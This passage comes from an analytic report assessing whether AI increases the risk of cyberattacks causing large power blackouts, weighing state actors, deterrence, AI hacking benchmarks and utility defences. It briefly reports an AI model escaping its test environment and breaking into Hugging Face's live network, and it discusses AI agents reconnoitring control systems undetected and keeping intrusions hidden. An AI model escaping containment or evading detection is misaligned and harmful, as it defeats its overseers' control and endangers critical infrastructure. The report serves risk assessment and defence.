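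AI has gone further in attacks on ordinary computer networks. The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was largely automated. Booz Allen, a consultancy with cybersecurity clients, describes two later cases in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen concludes that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion by itself. That seems right for office IT, but neither case involved industrial equipment.

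### Does AI supply the missing knowledge?

Some specialists think AI is removing the need for years of industrial experience. Help Net Security points out that Claude told an attacker why the Monterrey gateway mattered, though the attacker had not been looking for it. Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that capable agents can work out much of what they need to know about a target during the attack.

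The opposing view is that AI mainly helps attackers exploit old weaknesses faster, but doesn't help them learn how a particular grid works. A version of this view predates ChatGPT. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that using machine learning to model industrial processes would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones.

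CSET's prediction now looks too strong. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 usually achieved a physical effect without being told how the controller was set up, something ZionSiphon's developers did not manage. An unskilled attacker with a similar model and access to a poorly protected controller could plausibly cause damage that would previously have required an engineer.

The sceptics have a better case about a large blackout. Models have learned general engineering from manuals and textbooks, but those sources do not show how a specific utility has set its protection, which switches supply which districts or how quickly its staff can take manual control. Attackers have to collect that information inside the network, as they did in Ukraine. AI can help them make sense of it faster, and GPT-5.1 already did well on CritBench's configuration files. But the agents in PLCBench learned partly by trial and error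 with nobody watching. Similar experiments on a live grid could trip equipment or alert the control room before the attackers were ready.

AI may help more with the amount of work. A large attack probably requires studying many sites, and skilled people are scarce. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI could quietly map industrial systems without the time limits human hackers face. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said AI agents can already do reconnaissance without necessarily triggering alerts. If they are right, a team that could once prepare an attack on three companies might now prepare one on thirty. The team would still have to keep all thirty intrusions hidden, and the attack on Poland showed that losing thirty small sites may not destabilise a grid.

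Restrictions on the best models also limit who benefits, at least for now. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the strongest hacking capabilities, and that open-weight models had not caught up. It cited estimates that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at hacking, around four to seven months behind. Opus 4.6 completed only 1.4 of the seven steps in Cooling Tower, so a model at that level would probably not get an unskilled group very far into a control network. But even if the gap grew to a year or two, open-weight models would match today's best well before 2030.

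AI has therefore probably raised the chance of a small blackout more than that of a major one. A less skilled group can now attempt an attack on a single badly protected site, and some of these attempts will eventually succeed. The attackers who gain most from AI in causing a major blackout are still likely to be states that already have hidden access, employ engineers who understand power systems, and can wait for the right moment.

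## Whether states would attack and whether defenders can keep up

States are better placed than anyone else to cause a major blackout, but they have a lot to lose from trying. Chinese hackers have had access to US infrastructure for years without cutting the power. A forecast therefore depends partly on why they have held back, whether AI would change that, and whether utilities can fix their weaknesses before less cautious attackers match states' abilities.

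### China's hidden access

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported that CISA, the NSA and the FBI had high confidence that the group was prepositioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology (OT). The agencies thought it was preparing for a major crisis or a war with the United States.

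The agencies inferred this mainly from the group's behaviour. Its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. Once it had working passwords, it did little except study the network and check that it could still get in, and it kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Most of the known intrusions were in office IT, but in one confirmed case the hackers had reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second. China denies any involvement, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

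The hackers have since moved closer to the equipment. Dragos (2026) reported that Voltzite, its name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, got into US pipeline operations and from there into the engineers' computers. Dragos also saw Voltzite copying configuration files and alarm data and investigating what would make an industrial process shut down. An AI model can't get this site-specific knowledge from textbooks, and Voltzite is collecting it well ahead of any attack. Dragos found a second group, which it calls Sylvanite, inside US electric and water utilities. Sylvanite breaks into organisations and hands the access to Voltzite.

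Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries. He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the hackers, but that many water utilities never would. His view of the electricity companies is somewhat reassuring, because a major blackout would probably have to involve large ones. However, CISA noted that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones.

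### Does fear of retaliation hold states back?

People who think AI changes little usually argue that the most capable states may already be able to black out a large area, but don't because the victim would hit back. On this view, AI makes the attack cheaper, but cost wasn't what stopped them. General Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA and Cyber Command, said in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to such an attack, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

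The argument is fairly convincing in peacetime but much weaker in war. Russia was already fighting Ukraine when its hackers cut the power there, so it had little further retaliation to fear. But a country at war can also use missiles, and Russian missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than Russian hackers have. In a war with the United States, however, China could hardly fire missiles at the US mainland without risking a nuclear exchange, so a cyberattack on the grid would be more attractive.

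Taiwan is the most obvious trigger for such a war. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. It predicted that if the United States did intervene in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to US transport. The assessment's cyber section has no similar prediction for electricity, though it describes China and Russia as continuing to preposition themselves for attacks on the United States.

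The 2026 intelligence assessment may understate cyber risks, as The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon as a campaign to prepare attacks for a crisis or conflict, according to MeriTalk, but the 2026 cyber section does not mention the group. Presenting the new assessment to the Senate, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) said that AI would likely accelerate cyber threats, but that both attackers and defenders would use it to become faster and more effective.

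If China blacked out part of the United States during a war, the attack might not count as AI-enabled, because China has spent years gaining access without much apparent help from AI and might have succeeded anyway.

Deterrence also seems to work better against very large attacks than against smaller ones. Poland's NATO membership did not stop hackers linked to Russia from attacking its energy companies in December 2025. If the reports about the British power plant are right, Iran-backed hackers shut it down even though Britain was not fighting in the Iran war. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, treats this as a warning to Americans. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which a state limits its attack to about a million customers, roughly the threshold for a major blackout, so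 that retaliation is not certain. A state that would never risk a catastrophic blackout might therefore still risk a major one, especially if it thought it could deny responsibility.

### Attackers with less to lose

Iran is probably the best test of what happens when deterrence fails. The United States and Israel began bombing it in late February 2026, so it had a strong motive to attack and less to lose than most countries. In March, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran remained intent on carrying out cyberattacks against the United States and its allies, but had struggled to respond to Israeli cyberattacks during the 12-day war of 2025. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported later that month that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. There is still no public record of Iranian hackers cutting power to Americans.

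Iran's leaders may have been holding back, but it seems more likely that they lacked the ability. If so, AI matters more for Iran than for China, because it could supply some of the skill that Iran lacks. The NCSC forecast in May 2025 that AI-enabled hacking tools would "highly likely" spread to a wider range of states and other groups by 2027. Such an attacker would still have to prepare for months without being noticed, and Iran would have to do so while the US government was looking hard for Iranian hackers.

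Criminals have a different motive, which is to make money. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups attacking industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 the year before, and they hit about 3,300 organisations. Blacking out a million people would bring these groups far more attention from governments and probably not much more money. They are more likely to cause a small blackout, either by accident or because a company shuts down its own equipment after an attack, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

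Deterrence can't prevent accidents by states either. Nakasone suggested that a state with access to systems critical to food and water supplies could cause an outage unintentionally if it lost control of an AI agent. The experts Axios spoke to tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. An agent exploring a utility's control network could trip equipment, but an accident at one company would rarely leave a million people without power for a day unless the grid was already under strain.

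### What a $100 billion attack would take

Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is the most detailed analysis of a very large attack. He estimated that an attack on the US grid would have to cause a catastrophic blackout to do $100 billion in economic damage.

GovAI's claim that this scenario is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record is about right. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours is 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack on Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours, which makes the GovAI scenario about 12,400 times as large. Counting 2.5 people per customer would lower the ratio to about 5,000, while assuming an average outage of three hours instead of six would double it.

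Van der Merwe considered two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could start a cascading blackout and then stop operators from restoring power. He found no single technical step that makes either impossible. The main obstacle is organisational, because the attackers would have to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

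He concluded that AI companies and governments should not use the $100 billion scenario as a trigger for costly precautions specific to it. AI would probably pose worse dangers in other areas before it let low-skilled people carry out such an attack. It is unclear how much AI help for the most capable states would change the risk, since they may already be able to carry out such an attack and seem unwilling to do so outside a war. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks qualitatively easier, and he thought it might be a more useful threshold.

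A major blackout is easier still to cause. If damage is proportional to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, GovAI's figures imply about $143 per person per day. At that rate, a $10 billion attack would leave something like 10 million people without power for a week, and the smallest major blackout, with one million people losing power for a day, would cause only about $143 million in damage. These figures are rough, because damage probably rises faster than this as an outage continues. But GovAI's reasons for doubting a catastrophic blackout clearly apply much less to a major one, which might require attacks on only a few well-chosen targets. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects the "big one" to hit one industry or a few high-value targets, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

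### Could teams of AI agents do the coordinating?

If the main obstacle is the number of skilled people needed, AI agents are an obvious way around it. One agent could study each utility, and others could combine the findings into a plan. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest test network cost $168, so the direct cost of a hundred intrusions at that price would be about $17,000. Intrusions into real utilities would cost more, but a state could easily afford a thousand times as much, or $17 million.

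Keeping a hundred intrusions secret is harder. Suppose defenders have an independent 5% chance of discovering each one before the attack. The chance that all stay hidden is then about 60% with ten targets and 0.6% with a hundred. Agents running on the same model may also leave similar traces, so finding one would help defenders find the rest.

The attackers wouldn't necessarily need perfect secrecy, though. US agencies and their partners first publicly exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023, and Dragos found it still active almost three years later. An attacker that lost a third of its access could carry on with the rest if it had planned for some losses.

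The attack itself would be the hardest part to automate. Agents would have to act on many different systems within minutes and predict how the grid would react, without being able to rehearse on the real one. A mistake at one site could alert operators at the others or cause the attack there to fail. AI agents could therefore plausibly increase the number of targets a skilled team can manage from a few to a few dozen before 2030, which would matter a good deal for a major blackout. They seem much less likely to let an unskilled group manage hundreds.

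### How slowly utilities fix their weaknesses

Defenders will also face more attempts from ordinary hackers. In 2025 the NCSC expected AI to shorten the gap between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack, which was already down to days. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reported that the gap could shrink to hours. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, saw a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a probability of about 40–50%.

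The NCSC has since become more worried. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. The agency thought China was probably the best equipped to carry out such attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). An AI-powered attack on a hospital or a water company would also fulfil the warning, even if it did little harm, so this isn't a forecast of a blackout.

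Utilities can't fix flaws within hours, since they often have to wait for a suitable moment to update control equipment. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median time between the disclosure of a flaw and a public method for exploiting it was 24 days. About a quarter of the security notices Dragos reviewed came with no fix from the manufacturer. But Dragos judged that only 2% of the flaws relevant to industrial systems needed immediate action, so a utility that prioritizes well has far less to do than the total number of flaws suggests.

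Poor monitoring is probably a bigger problem than slow patching. *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (Lee, 2026) draws on the company's security tests, exercises and investigations. It found that 56% of the organisations had no view of what was happening in their OT networks. In 80% of the exercises, participants struggled to detect and respond to an attack before it affected the physical process. The report also found that 82% of organisations had no criteria for deciding when a malfunction should prompt a search for hackers. Without such criteria, an attack can be mistaken for an ordinary fault, as when the owner of the Polish heat plant first blamed a maintenance engineer.

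Dragos sells OT monitoring, and its customers are not a random sample of utilities. The figures also cover many industries, and large electricity companies probably do better than average. Still, hackers have stayed undetected in US utilities for years, so the overall picture is likely right.

### What still protects the grid

The best protection against a long blackout is that staff can run much of a grid without its computers, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015 and 2016. North American utilities practise responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks every two years in GridEx, run by NERC, which sets the continent's grid reliability standards. Better AI would not stop an engineer from driving to a substation and closing a switch by hand. But a simultaneous attack on many sites could leave too few staff to operate them all, and manual operation doesn't help much if the attackers have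 destroyed equipment that takes months to replace.

The variety of equipment protects utilities less than it used to. An attack designed for one utility's systems often won't work on another's, so attackers used to need more specialists. The PLCBench results suggest that variety now mainly delays attackers, and that the delay will shrink each year.

The spread of wind, solar and batteries has mixed effects on grid security. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) points out that dispersed generation forces an attacker to hit more targets, though it is not a complete defence. Lee is more worried. He thinks Poland was protected partly by its old-fashioned grid, which gets more than half of its power from coal and other thermal plants and has strong connections to its neighbours. The heavy spinning turbines in thermal plants have inertia, which slows sudden changes in the grid's frequency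 and gives operators more time to react. Grids with more renewable power tend to have less inertia, and their many small sites often fall outside the strictest security rules. AI agents are also well suited to the repetitive work of breaking into hundreds of similar, poorly protected sites.

Defenders can use AI too, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did with Claude. AI could also watch OT networks for unusual behaviour, which would help most at utilities with few security staff. But a utility has to collect the data before AI can analyse it, and more than half of the organisations in Lee's figures don't collect it. He also warned that companies are installing AI in their operations before they can monitor those operations, which will make it harder to tell an attack from an AI error.

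### Who gains more before 2030

Specialists differ on this partly because they have different periods and different kinds of damage in mind. The NCSC forecasts that, up to 2027, well-prepared organisations will keep pace with attackers while others fall behind. Chichester saw an opportunity for defenders, but only if they acted immediately. John Halstead of GovAI, quoted in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped — for now at least*, was fairly relaxed about catastrophic attacks, at least with the AI models of the time, because the total damage from past cyberattacks has been modest. Past damage is a weaker guide now that models can break into well-defended test networks by themselves.

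Lee's evidence suggests that good defence works where companies pay for it. Organisations with thorough OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days in 2025, compared with 42 days across the industry. Companies that invest in monitoring are probably better run in other ways too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

Attackers will probably gain more from AI than defenders over the next three years in breaking into systems and looking around, because they can adopt a new model in a day while utilities replace control equipment over many years. Their advantage is much smaller in keeping the power off, because they still have to overcome automatic protection and experienced staff. In the longer run, defenders could catch up by using AI to find and fix flaws before equipment is installed. Lee expects new US regulations to help companies find Volt Typhoon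 within three to five years of early 2026, so much of the benefit may arrive only around 2030 or later.
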